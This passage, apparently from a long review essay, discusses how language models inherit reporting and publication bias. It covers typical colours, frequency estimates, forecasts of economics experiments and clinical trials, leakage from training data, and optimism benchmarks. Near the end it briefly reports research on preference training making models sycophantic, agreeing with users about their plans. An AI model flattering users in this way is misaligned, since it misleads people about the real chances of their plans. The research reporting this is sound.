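Kauf and colleagues found that language models distinguish possible from impossible events more reliably than likely from unlikely ones. Depending on the model, they gave the possible version, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" rather than "The laptop bought the teacher", the higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When the alternative was only unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they favored the likely version in 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, was still 11 points below people.

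Reporting bias may not be the only cause of this gap. Some errors involved rare words such as "milliner", and at most one of the five models preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to the reverse, which is not especially newsworthy.

Language models also distinguish impossible events from possible ones less reliably than these results suggest. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models on pairs in which the impossible sentence fitted the topic and the possible one did not. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

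The selection formula gives impossible events a zero share of text, but it counts events, while a language model predicts words. "Brake" often appears near "car", so the topic raises its probability even in a nonsensical sentence, such as one in which a brake issues a parking ticket. Michaelov and colleagues measured only sentence probabilities. An assistant could give "brake" too much probability in that sentence and still answer correctly when asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

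### The colour of a banana

Typical colours are easier to test than events because ordinary people know the right answers. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then counted phrases in Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

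The counts show that writers follow the maxim of quantity. Writers put a colour before an object's name in 20% of mentions if the object can be any colour, like a car or a shirt, but in only 5.6% if it has one typical colour, like carrots or spinach.

The models that Paik and colleagues tested largely reflected this text. For objects with one typical colour, the phrase counts gave the right colour 44% of the time, and the best versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT gave it 43%, 40% and 34% of the time. The models' estimates were closer to the text than to people's judgements. Models trained on images as well as text did better.

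*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same for shape, material and size, and larger models did no better. Among objects with one typical colour, the colour given most often in Wikipedia matched people's judgement for 35.5%, while the colour given most often in a collection of images labelled by people matched for 80.2%. People describing a picture evidently mention obvious colours more often than people writing encyclopedia articles. The most common colour for penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because it has an article on a species called the blue penguin.

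The models in both studies were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. Counting phrases gave the most typical colour for 36% of the 521 objects, and Google's PaLM, the largest model, gave it for 65%. For objects with one typical colour, PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 both exceeded 80%. Of PaLM's ten answers marked wrong for these objects, only one, a red picnic basket, was clearly wrong. The others came from ambiguous questions or from how the researchers built the data set.

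Liu and colleagues correlated the models' answers with data from people and from text to see which they matched more closely. The results depended on whether the prompt included worked examples.

| Model and number of parameters | With people, no examples | With text counts, no examples | With people, five examples | With text counts, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
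| PaLM, 62 billion | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Without examples, even the largest models followed the text more closely than they followed people. With five examples, the three largest models in the table followed people more closely. Liu and colleagues emphasise size, which clearly mattered, since the smallest PaLM gained less from the examples. But the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was the same model in both conditions, so it already contained information about typical colours that its continuations did not reflect without examples. The examples probably made it clearer that the question was about real objects and not about which words go together.

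The comparison is limited because Google's book counts are only a stand-in for the models' training text and cover only short phrases. A large model may have memorised longer passages that state the colour outright, in which case it recalled the answer rather than inferred it. The prompt also included the word "most", and the model may have learned that writers who use that word tend to describe typical cases.

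People can also pick up a skew from language. Kauf and colleagues review work finding that blind people's beliefs about animals' colours match the inadequate descriptions that sighted people give.

### Recovering what nobody states

A model can work out that bananas are yellow even if "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", because other sentences also give evidence about their colour. Recipes advise waiting until bananas turn yellow, paint makers sell a shade called banana yellow, and shoppers complain that the bananas were still green. Suppose each of three such clues is ten times as likely to appear if the typical banana is yellow as if it is green. If the clues are independent, together they favour yellow by 1,000 to 1. The phrase counts, treated as direct evidence of colour, favour green by 4.3 to 1, so the combined odds still favour yellow by about 230 to 1. A model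 that has also learned that people mention colours mainly when they are unusual could even treat "green banana" as evidence for yellow.

This works well for colours because there are few possible answers and each clue distinguishes sharply between them. It works less well for outcome frequencies. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program installs successfully 80% or 95% of the time. Sentences such as "it usually installs without trouble" would be common in both cases. If each is only 1.1 times as likely at 95% as at 80%, the model would need 73 independent clues to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of 95%. The clues are unlikely to be independent, because the same habits affect what everybody writes.

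An object's typical colour also changes little from place to place, whereas an installation's failure rate depends on the version, the computer and the person doing it. Knowing an object's most common colour is also easier than knowing how often the object has that colour. Large models probably learn the most common outcome too, which is that installations usually succeed, but someone deciding whether to make a backup first needs to know how often they fail.

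In their study of image captions, Kamath and colleagues left out colours for a similar reason. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can combine what it has learned about black and about horses. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look different, so knowing one helps little with the other. Outcomes often resemble the second case, since failed bridges and failed marriages have little in common apart from the word "failed".

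Scale can help when the missing fact leaves traces elsewhere in the corpus, but it helps less when writers leave out the same kind of information everywhere. This distinction helps to reconcile the colour results with Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that scale does not overcome reporting bias. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, contain a usable description of where one thing is in relation to another. Even the best of the commercial models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, answered only 65% of the questions involving negation correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

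Artificial captions did not solve the problem. One data set contained many captions written by GPT-4, which often got positions and counts wrong. Asking people for the missing information worked better. When annotators captioned 100 photographs under the standard instructions of a well-known data set, two captions mentioned what came before or after, and two mentioned something absent. When the instructions asked for both, 44 captions mentioned what came before or after, and 52 mentioned something absent. Kamath and colleagues did not have the resources to train a large model on such captions. In a small test, they trained a model on 26,000 more examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%.

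### Frequency questions put to recent models

More recent research compares models' estimates with official statistics. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from ten sources on the US population, including arrest records and surveys of health, drug use, work and household finances. They concluded that models "perform poorly overall".

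Their questions are often about narrow groups, such as the probability that a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 has diabetes. Each added detail makes the estimate harder. Plečko and colleagues cite a classical statistical result that, in the worst case, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of traits. Halving the error then takes 8 times as many cases with one trait and 64 times as many with four. This worst case applies even to a perfectly representative sample.

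They also argue that a model with the wrong frequencies isn't guaranteed to be right about the effects of an action, even if it has the causes right. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the model will be wrong. For example, a model could overestimate or underestimate how common diabetes is and still predict correctly that a drug lowers blood sugar.

Part of the poor performance may come from the benchmark's question format. In one format, the model must answer yes or no to questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" For models whose internal probabilities are not public, the researchers repeat the question many times and compare the share of yes answers with the survey. If 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, a model that always gives the likelier answer will answer no every time, which implies a rate of zero. Such a model could fail this test even if it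 had learned the correct rate. The benchmark also has a second format, so this may not explain all the errors.

Other work confirms that a model's repeated answers are a poor guide to the distribution it can describe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should come up equally often, and found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option led another by more than 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use, making it over a million times as probable. Developers can raise a setting called temperature to make answers more varied, but even a temperature of 2 would only halve that lead, leaving the favoured option about 1,100 times as probable.

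The option a model favours can also depend on irrelevant details. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose at random from left, right, up, down and fire. They tended to choose up, but when the prompt listed up and down first, they tended to choose left and right. They favoured 7 and 42 when asked for random numbers. The models showed a good understanding of the distributions they were supposed to sample from.

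This matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate a plan. If a developer has a model simulate a database migration 1,000 times, the migration may fail in every run or in none, regardless of the failure rate the model would estimate if asked directly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* cites work finding that in opinion surveys, too, asking a model to describe the distribution of answers gives better results than collecting its answers one at a time.

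Models also state their estimates with far too much confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as disease rates and labour market figures, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Depending on the model, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently help.

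A technique called conformal prediction widened the ranges until they contained the true value as often as intended. It uses the size of a model's errors on questions with known answers to decide how wide its ranges should be on new ones. The wider ranges represent the uncertainty better, but they don't correct a skewed estimate. In a preliminary experiment, searching the web modestly helped the weaker models and made the accurate ones worse.

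The models did well on commonly discussed topics and struggled with specialised health data, as one would expect if they mostly recall published figures when these are easy to find and have to infer the rest. *OpenEstimate* (2025), another benchmark, tries to rule out recall by computing new statistics. It filters a large data set by one to three conditions and calculates an average for the people or cases that remain. That figure is unlikely to appear in a corpus.

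Even text that states how often something happens can mislead if it uses words instead of numbers. European guidance on drug labels defines a "common" side effect as one that affects up to 1 in 10 people and a "rare" one as affecting up to 1 in 1,000, but patients often misread these terms. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) describes a study in which language models amplified such misunderstandings. Because this distortion comes from how people understand frequency words, it can occur even if the corpus includes every side effect.

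Models misjudged many frequencies in these tests, but their overall accuracy doesn't show whether reporting bias is the cause. If it is, models should overestimate the frequency of newsworthy events and underestimate that of dull ones. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked this by asking current models about causes of death, accidents and everyday events and comparing their errors with press coverage.

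Lichtenstein and colleagues' list of 41 causes of death would be a natural starting point. Asking about homicide in the whole United States would mostly test whether a model has memorized an official table, so it would be better to ask about particular age groups, states and years, and then check whether the models' errors grow with the amount of coverage each cause receives. No agency counts everyday events such as dropped glasses and failed installations, so researchers would first have to collect the real frequencies, perhaps by asking people to keep diaries.

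## How well language models forecast real experiments

Researchers record how experiments turn out, so they can describe an intervention to a language model, ask it to predict the effect, and compare the prediction with the result. If models have absorbed the literature's bias toward positive findings, they should predict too many successes and overestimate the size of effects.

### Why the release date matters

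A model's training cut-off is roughly the date of the latest text in its corpus. If a result came out before then, the corpus may contain it, and the model may recall the answer instead of predicting it, which researchers call leakage. An answer counts as a forecast only if the result came out after the cut-off and the model couldn't look it up. Using results from earlier trials of the same drug isn't leakage, since a human forecaster would use them too.

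Leakage raises a model's test score because recalled answers are usually right. If a model remembers 40% of the results in a test and predicts 60% of the others correctly, it scores 40% + 60% × 60% = 76%. That score overstates how well it would forecast new experiments.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) described 276 experiments from leading economics journals to a GPT model and asked it to choose between the real conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that the variables were unrelated. It chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions. The papers date from 2000 to 2024, so the training text probably included many of the results. The researchers looked separately at papers from 2024 to check for memorisation, but economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the training text may have included some of those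 results too.

Older collections of clinical trials have the same weakness. *DeepImagine* (2026), a study of trial prediction, notes that they include trials whose outcomes probably appear in standard training text.

Leakage can also hide a bias inherited from the training text. A model that reproduces a published success from its training data is scored as having predicted it, even if the same model's forecasts would be far too optimistic for a treatment absent from that data.

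It is hard to find out when a result first became public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built a platform for forecasting the results of drug trials. Their software searches the web for the earliest mention of each trial's results and discards the trial if it finds one from before the test's start date. To check the software, a researcher took 50 trials it had kept and spent two to four hours on each, searching for earlier results. The researcher found none for 49 of them. The exception was a blurry photograph of a conference poster, which the trial's lead researcher had posted on LinkedIn.

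Wang and colleagues released one set of questions about trials with no public results before 31 January 2025 and another with a start date of 31 August 2025. The training data of Claude Opus 4.5 runs to August 2025, so leakage could help it on the first set but not the second. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a model that always predicts success scores 50%.

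| Forecaster | Did the trial meet its target? Winter | Summer | Did the drug beat the comparison? Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 58% | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 58% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 70% | 59% | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest | 72% | 66% | 64% | 62% |

Opus 4.5 fell by 22 points on the first kind of question from the winter set to the summer set, probably mostly because the summer questions were harder. GPT-5, which Wang and colleagues treat as free of leakage on both sets, fell by 19 points, and Opus 4.5 did better in summer on the second kind of question. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to the results may have helped Opus 4.5 on the winter set, but leakage accounts for a few points of its fall at most.

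The random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, used facts such as a trial's size and phase. It beat all three language models on the summer questions about targets, though there were only about 150 such questions.

### Simulated participants and GPT-4

The best-known early results come from survey experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a range of Americans would answer after seeing each version of the experimental material, then compared the answers between versions.

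*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation also remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cut-off, so leakage can't explain all of it.

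GPT-4 nevertheless systematically overestimated the effects. The correlation can still be high because it measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the results. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1. A campaign that relied on the model would choose the best message but expect three times the actual benefit.

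Researchers can also ask a model to forecast a result directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Again, the correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts were exaggerated.

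Cui and colleagues found a clearer sign of exaggeration when they replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, a paper on using models to conduct interviews, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, and distorted effect sizes. Cui and colleagues' working paper also reports that GPT-4 produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original experiment had found none.

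A model that had learned from a literature with few null results might well behave this way. But simulated participants could produce the same pattern without any publication bias, because their answers vary too little. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) describes this lack of variety in GPT-3.5 when it stands in for participants. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* also notes that simulated people often give less varied answers than real ones.

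In a hypothetical example, a message raises average support for a policy by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and researchers survey 100 people who saw it and 100 who didn't.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Standard deviation of answers | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Effect size | 0.13 SD | 0.40 SD |
| Difference ÷ its standard error | 0.9 | 2.8 |
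| Statistically significant (above 1.96) | No | Yes |

The model predicted the change in average support exactly, but it turned a null result into a significant one and tripled the effect size.

Simulated participants may also react too uniformly, which would exaggerate the change in points. If 40% of real participants pay attention to the message and rise by 0.5 points, while the rest ignore it, the average rises by 0.2. If every simulated participant reacts like an attentive person, the average rises by 0.5. The GPT-4 studies don't separate these explanations from inherited publication bias.

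Early tests on clinical trials didn't involve simulated people, and there the errors did lean towards success. Jin and colleagues compared language models in 2024 with HINT, an older system designed to predict whether trials succeed. The language models were as good as HINT at predicting success but missed trials that failed, according to Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*

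A model that had learned from journals might do this. Leakage could also have this effect, because successful trials are more likely to appear in journals. A model that recalls some successes and few failures will identify successes better than failures, even if it has no general bias toward predicting success.

### Economic experiments released in 2026

The strongest evidence on current models comes from asking them directly for an effect size and comparing their answers with results released after their training cut-offs. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used two public registers in which researchers describe an experiment before they have its results. The experiments covered subjects such as school phone bans, AI tutoring and discrimination in nursing home admissions. Of the 39 studies that met the initial requirements, 37 used some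 form of random assignment.

Two language models wrote and checked questions using only these descriptions. Of 14,103 questions, 5,307 matched a number in the eventual papers. After further checks, the main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released in 2026.

Vivalt excluded a paper if any of its results had appeared early, for example in a seminar abstract, slides or a programme report. The forecasting models had no web access and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the remaining papers but did recognise some results from excluded papers, so asking them was a useful check.

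Each model forecast results only from papers released after its own cut-off. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD. Simply predicting the average effect of the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 SD, even though this used results that nobody could have known in advance.

The median error doesn't reflect the largest mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 SD, and a few papers account for much of the total squared error. Its mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes most, was 39% lower than from predicting the average of the other papers and 47% lower than from always predicting zero. Chance variation in the experiments adds to the measured error, and removing it lowers the mean squared error from 0.021 to about 0.015.

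Undetected leakage would probably make a few papers look unusually easy to forecast. Vivalt therefore removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample, and every model still did better than the simple average.

The models also gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest, 65%. These ranges were far better calibrated than the overconfident ones that models gave for population statistics in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, although the tasks differ and Vivalt's models had a detailed description of each study.

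### What a slope below 1 means

To see whether the forecasts were the right size, Vivalt drew the straight line that best predicts the reported effect from the forecast:

reported effect = intercept + slope × forecast

On the papers released since May, the slope was 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If the line passes through zero, a forecast of 0.50 SD corresponds to an average reported effect of about 0.43 to 0.45 SD. A policymaker who funds the interventions with the highest forecasts should therefore expect somewhat smaller effects than the models predict.

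A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too spread out. High forecasts are too high on average and, for the same reason, low ones tend to be too low. It isn't a measure of optimism, as two invented forecasters show:

- One forecasts every effect as 0.10 SD larger than it is. Its slope is exactly 1, but it is always too optimistic.
- The other makes random errors that average zero. If those errors have one sixth of the variance of the true effects, its slope is 6/7, or 0.86, although it is not optimistic at all.

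Chance variation in the experimental results scatters them around the line but doesn't flatten the line on average, so it doesn't create this pattern.

Measuring optimism requires signed errors, meaning the forecast minus the result, with outcomes coded so that positive effects are good. Vivalt reports absolute and squared errors, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The paper does plot forecasts and results with good outcomes as positive, and negative values are rare in both. That rules out a model that expects success in a field where most results are harmful, but there could still be a smaller upward bias.

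The slopes also depend heavily on two papers, because every question has equal weight. A study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil supplied 319 of the 862 questions, and a study of nursing home admissions supplied 275. The registered plans for both included findings from a pilot, a small trial run before the main experiment. The nursing home plan, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Vivalt repeated the accuracy test without papers that had pilot findings, and GPT-6 Astra still did better than the simple average, with a mean squared error of 0.023 compared with 0.038. This result supports the forecasts' accuracy, but it doesn't show what the slope would be on the remaining 251 questions.

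Direct forecasts from recent models thus exaggerate differences between effects only modestly. This suggests that much of the earlier exaggeration came from having models simulate people, but the evidence is weak because the newer studies also used better models and different experiments.

### Clinical trials with the treatment hidden

A forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster knows nothing about the treatment. Someone who knows how patients with a disease usually respond to a placebo, and how much the groups in such trials tend to differ, can make a reasonable guess at the result without knowing which drug the trial tested. But a planner choosing between two drugs needs to know how the outcome depends on the drug.

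Koyun measured how much models use this information. The test draws on 7,207 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, and compares the treated group with a comparison group in each. Every system forecast the difference twice, once with the full description and once with the names and descriptions of the treatments removed. The "intervention-blind" version kept the disease, the eligibility rules, the outcome measure and whether the comparison group received an inactive control, such as a placebo, or another active treatment. Koyun's measure, interventional skill, is the share of the remaining error that disappears when the system can see the treatment:

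interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with treatment shown ÷ mean squared error with treatment hidden)

The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later. The middle columns of the table show how much lower each system's error was than that of a forecaster that always predicts the average difference from earlier trials. A skill of zero means knowing the treatment made no difference to the forecasts' accuracy, and a negative value means it made them worse.

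| System | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Simulator trained on the register | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |

For Sonnet 5, for example, 43.0% of the error remained when the treatment was shown and 53.8% when it was hidden, which gives a skill of 1 − 43.0 ÷ 53.8 = 0.20 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.31). Most of its accuracy came from knowing about the disease, the patients and the outcome measure. The intervals for the two smaller models reach zero.

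The simulator learned only from earlier trials in the register, and the drug information made its forecasts worse. The negative figure came mostly from the way the simulator processed text, since other designs scored between −0.05 and 0. Koyun concludes that the simulator had no detectable skill. Earlier trials of the same drug didn't help either. Koyun suggests that the language models learned about drugs from pharmacology texts and published results, which the register doesn't contain. If so, they learned from the same literature that underreports failed trials.

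The measure probably understates the models' knowledge, because the blind forecasts already used some information about the likely treatment. When Koyun asked Haiku 4.5 to guess the type of drug from the blind description, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

Leakage could instead inflate the score. None of the test trials falls after Sonnet 5's cut-off of January 2026, so by the standard Vivalt applied, its score of 0.20 doesn't come from forecasts. Koyun could run a test free of leakage only with Llama, whose training ended in December 2023. Llama's skill was 0.01 on 217 comparisons from later trials, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, and on the others it was 0.10. The sample of later trials is too small to show whether memory explains the difference.

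Koyun also swapped the treated and comparison groups in the description, and Sonnet 5 reversed the direction of its forecast in 86% of cases. This shows that its forecasts depend on which group receives which treatment. The result doesn't rule out memory, because a model that recalled a drug's advantage over placebo would also reverse its answer.

A prompt can leak results too. An earlier version of the test included group descriptions that trial staff had posted together with the results. About 14% of the comparisons had descriptions with words that hinted at the outcome, such as "responded" or "achieved". With those descriptions, Sonnet 5's skill was 0.27 instead of 0.20, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

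One of Koyun's checks comes close to testing for inherited optimism. It replaced the real treatment with an unrelated drug, using loratadine, an allergy medicine, in heart and metabolic trials and ezetimibe, a cholesterol medicine, in the rest. Across 644 comparisons with an inactive control, Sonnet 5 predicted an average difference between groups of 18.6 percentage points for the real treatment and 11.3 for the substitute. An allergy medicine should do almost nothing for most of these patients, so a forecaster who took the description literally would have predicted differences much closer to zero.

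Sonnet 5 may have learned that treatments tested against a placebo usually work, which is the impression published trials give. Or it may have inferred from the rest of the description that the trial tested an effective kind of drug, and given the odd substitute less weight. The averages also ignore direction, so they mix predicted benefits with predicted harms. The check shows that the model predicts an effect even when the named drug gives little reason to, but it doesn't show why.

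### Do the errors lean towards success?

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that models were too pessimistic about biology experiments, the opposite of what Chauhan expects. They asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the probability that a direct test had supported a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular type of cancer cell. They also gave the models results from related experiments.

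When one supported and one unsupported hypothesis were picked at random, Opus 5 had given the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%. But their probabilities were too low overall, and neither model did significantly better than always answering 50%.

The design of the test may explain part of this apparent pessimism. Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half were true. Outside the test, most drugs probably leave most genes largely unchanged, so a low starting estimate would be sensible. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses. The result is still evidence that models don't expect every scientific hypothesis to succeed. But it is weak evidence about how they estimate the chances of a new drug or policy, where the literature is more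 selective and its authors care more about the outcome.

When a test uses only published results, publication bias may affect the results that forecasts are scored against as well as the forecasts themselves. For example, if half of 1,000 registered experiments have an effect of 0.2 SD and half have none, the average effect is 0.10 SD. If researchers publish the two kinds at the rates that Franco and colleagues found for strong and null results, they will publish about 308 experiments with an effect and 104 without one, and the average published effect will be 0.15 SD.

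A model with this bias would forecast 0.15 SD on average, and the test would show no error. A model that forecast the true average would look too pessimistic by 0.05 SD, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's median error. The actual bias in Vivalt's sample may be much smaller, since registered experiments are harder to abandon quietly, but good calibration against released results can't rule out bias.

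The trial register only partly solves this problem. Sponsors can post results there without publishing a paper, so it should include failures that journals miss. But Koyun notes that sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials that are due to report, and that the type of sponsor is the strongest predictor of whether they do. If failed trials also take longer to report, a test that covers only the few months after a model's training cut-off will contain too many successes.

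No published study seems to have run the clinical trial test that *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposed in April 2026. *CT Open* comes closest, but its balanced accuracy doesn't show whether models wrongly predict success more often than failure.

The proposal needs two changes. It calls for completed trials, but it should also require that their results came out after the models' cut-offs, because leakage could otherwise spoil the test. It also emphasises the probabilities that models give to failed trials, and expects these to be too high. These should be considered alongside the probabilities for successful trials, because any uncertain forecaster gives failed trials some chance of success. If half of all trials succeed, a forecaster who answers 50% for every trial has no overall bias, but will look too optimistic about the failures and too pessimistic about the successes.

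A better measure is the average forecast minus the share of all trials that succeeded. The 240 trials in the summer set of *CT Open* would be enough for a rough estimate. With one question per trial, the standard error of the success rate would be at most about 3.2 percentage points, so an average forecast 7 points too high would be detectable.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests looking for the cause of any optimism by repeating the comparison in several medical fields and checking whether the error grows with each field's publication bias. If post-training makes a model generally optimistic, the model should overestimate success in every field, but if the optimism comes from the literature, the error should be largest in fields where the fewest failures are published.

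## Optimism that comes from later training

A model that overrates success may not have learned to do so from its pretraining corpus. Post-training also changes the probabilities a model gives, and it usually has two steps. Developers first train the base model on examples of good answers, which is still a form of next-word prediction. They then adjust the model towards the answers that people, or another model, prefer when comparing pairs.

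Next-word prediction pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text, but the second step, training on preferences, does not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

Miscalibration need not lean towards success, but training on human preferences could push it that way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree more with its user. To a first approximation, agreement increases if, among the base model's answers to a question that hints at what the user believes, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that don't. People who ask about their own plans often hope to hear that the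 plans will work, so a model that agrees more with its users may overestimate their chances of success.

### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a lean without needing to know how anything turned out. They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, small businesses, exercise habits and public policy, and tested each in three steps:

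1. Describe a situation, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar, and ask for the probability that the student passes the exam.
2. Give the same description in a separate prompt and ask for the probability that the student does not pass.
3. Calculate skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), with both probabilities in percent.

A model's skew is zero when its estimates of success and failure add up to 100%. Suppose it puts a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The skew is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimistic because the failure estimate implies an 85% chance of success, but the model gave only 70% when asked directly. The paper's abstract uses these figures to illustrate a distortion without giving its sign, and a reader could easily mistake the low chance of failure for optimism. Estimates of 70% and 45%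 would give an optimistic skew of +15.

Of the 16 models tested, 14 had a positive average skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. GLM-4.7-flash had the highest, at +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative average skew. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated it and the skew was zero.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its skew of 10. That fraction is rough because skew depends on two answers, and if both fell by 3.6 points, the skew would fall by 7.2.

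### What skew does and does not measure

Skew measures how inconsistent a model's estimates are, not how far they are from reality. Method A, the hypothetical method, succeeds 60% of the time but in 88% of written accounts. A model that copied those accounts would put success at 88% and failure at 12%. Its skew would be zero, although it would overestimate success by 28 percentage points.

The formula has a further weakness, which is easier to see after rearranging it:

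skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Skew stays the same when the two answers are swapped, so a model that gives 60% for success and 55% for failure has the same skew as one that gives 55% for success and 60% for failure. Positive skew therefore means that a model gives high numbers to whichever outcome the question mentions. Ordinary optimism raises the estimate for success and lowers the estimate for failure, and these changes can cancel out in the skew.

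Six models' average answers in a smaller run of the test show how much this matters. The last column is the success estimate minus the failure estimate, and this difference does depend on which outcome is the good one.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
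| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Sonnet 4.6 all rated failure as more likely than success. Haiku and Gemini did so by a wider margin than Sonnet, even though their skew is optimistic and Sonnet's is pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this problem, attributing GPT-5.4-mini's skew to inflation of both answers rather than optimism about outcomes. The last column can't show which model is right either, because the scenarios are invented and have no true answer.

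The same caveat applies to a pilot in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six had negative skews, from −13 to −69, which Cho and Koshiyama read as caution about acting. By the rearranged formula, these models' combined ratings for the two options were low, so they were reluctant to recommend either acting or holding back.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

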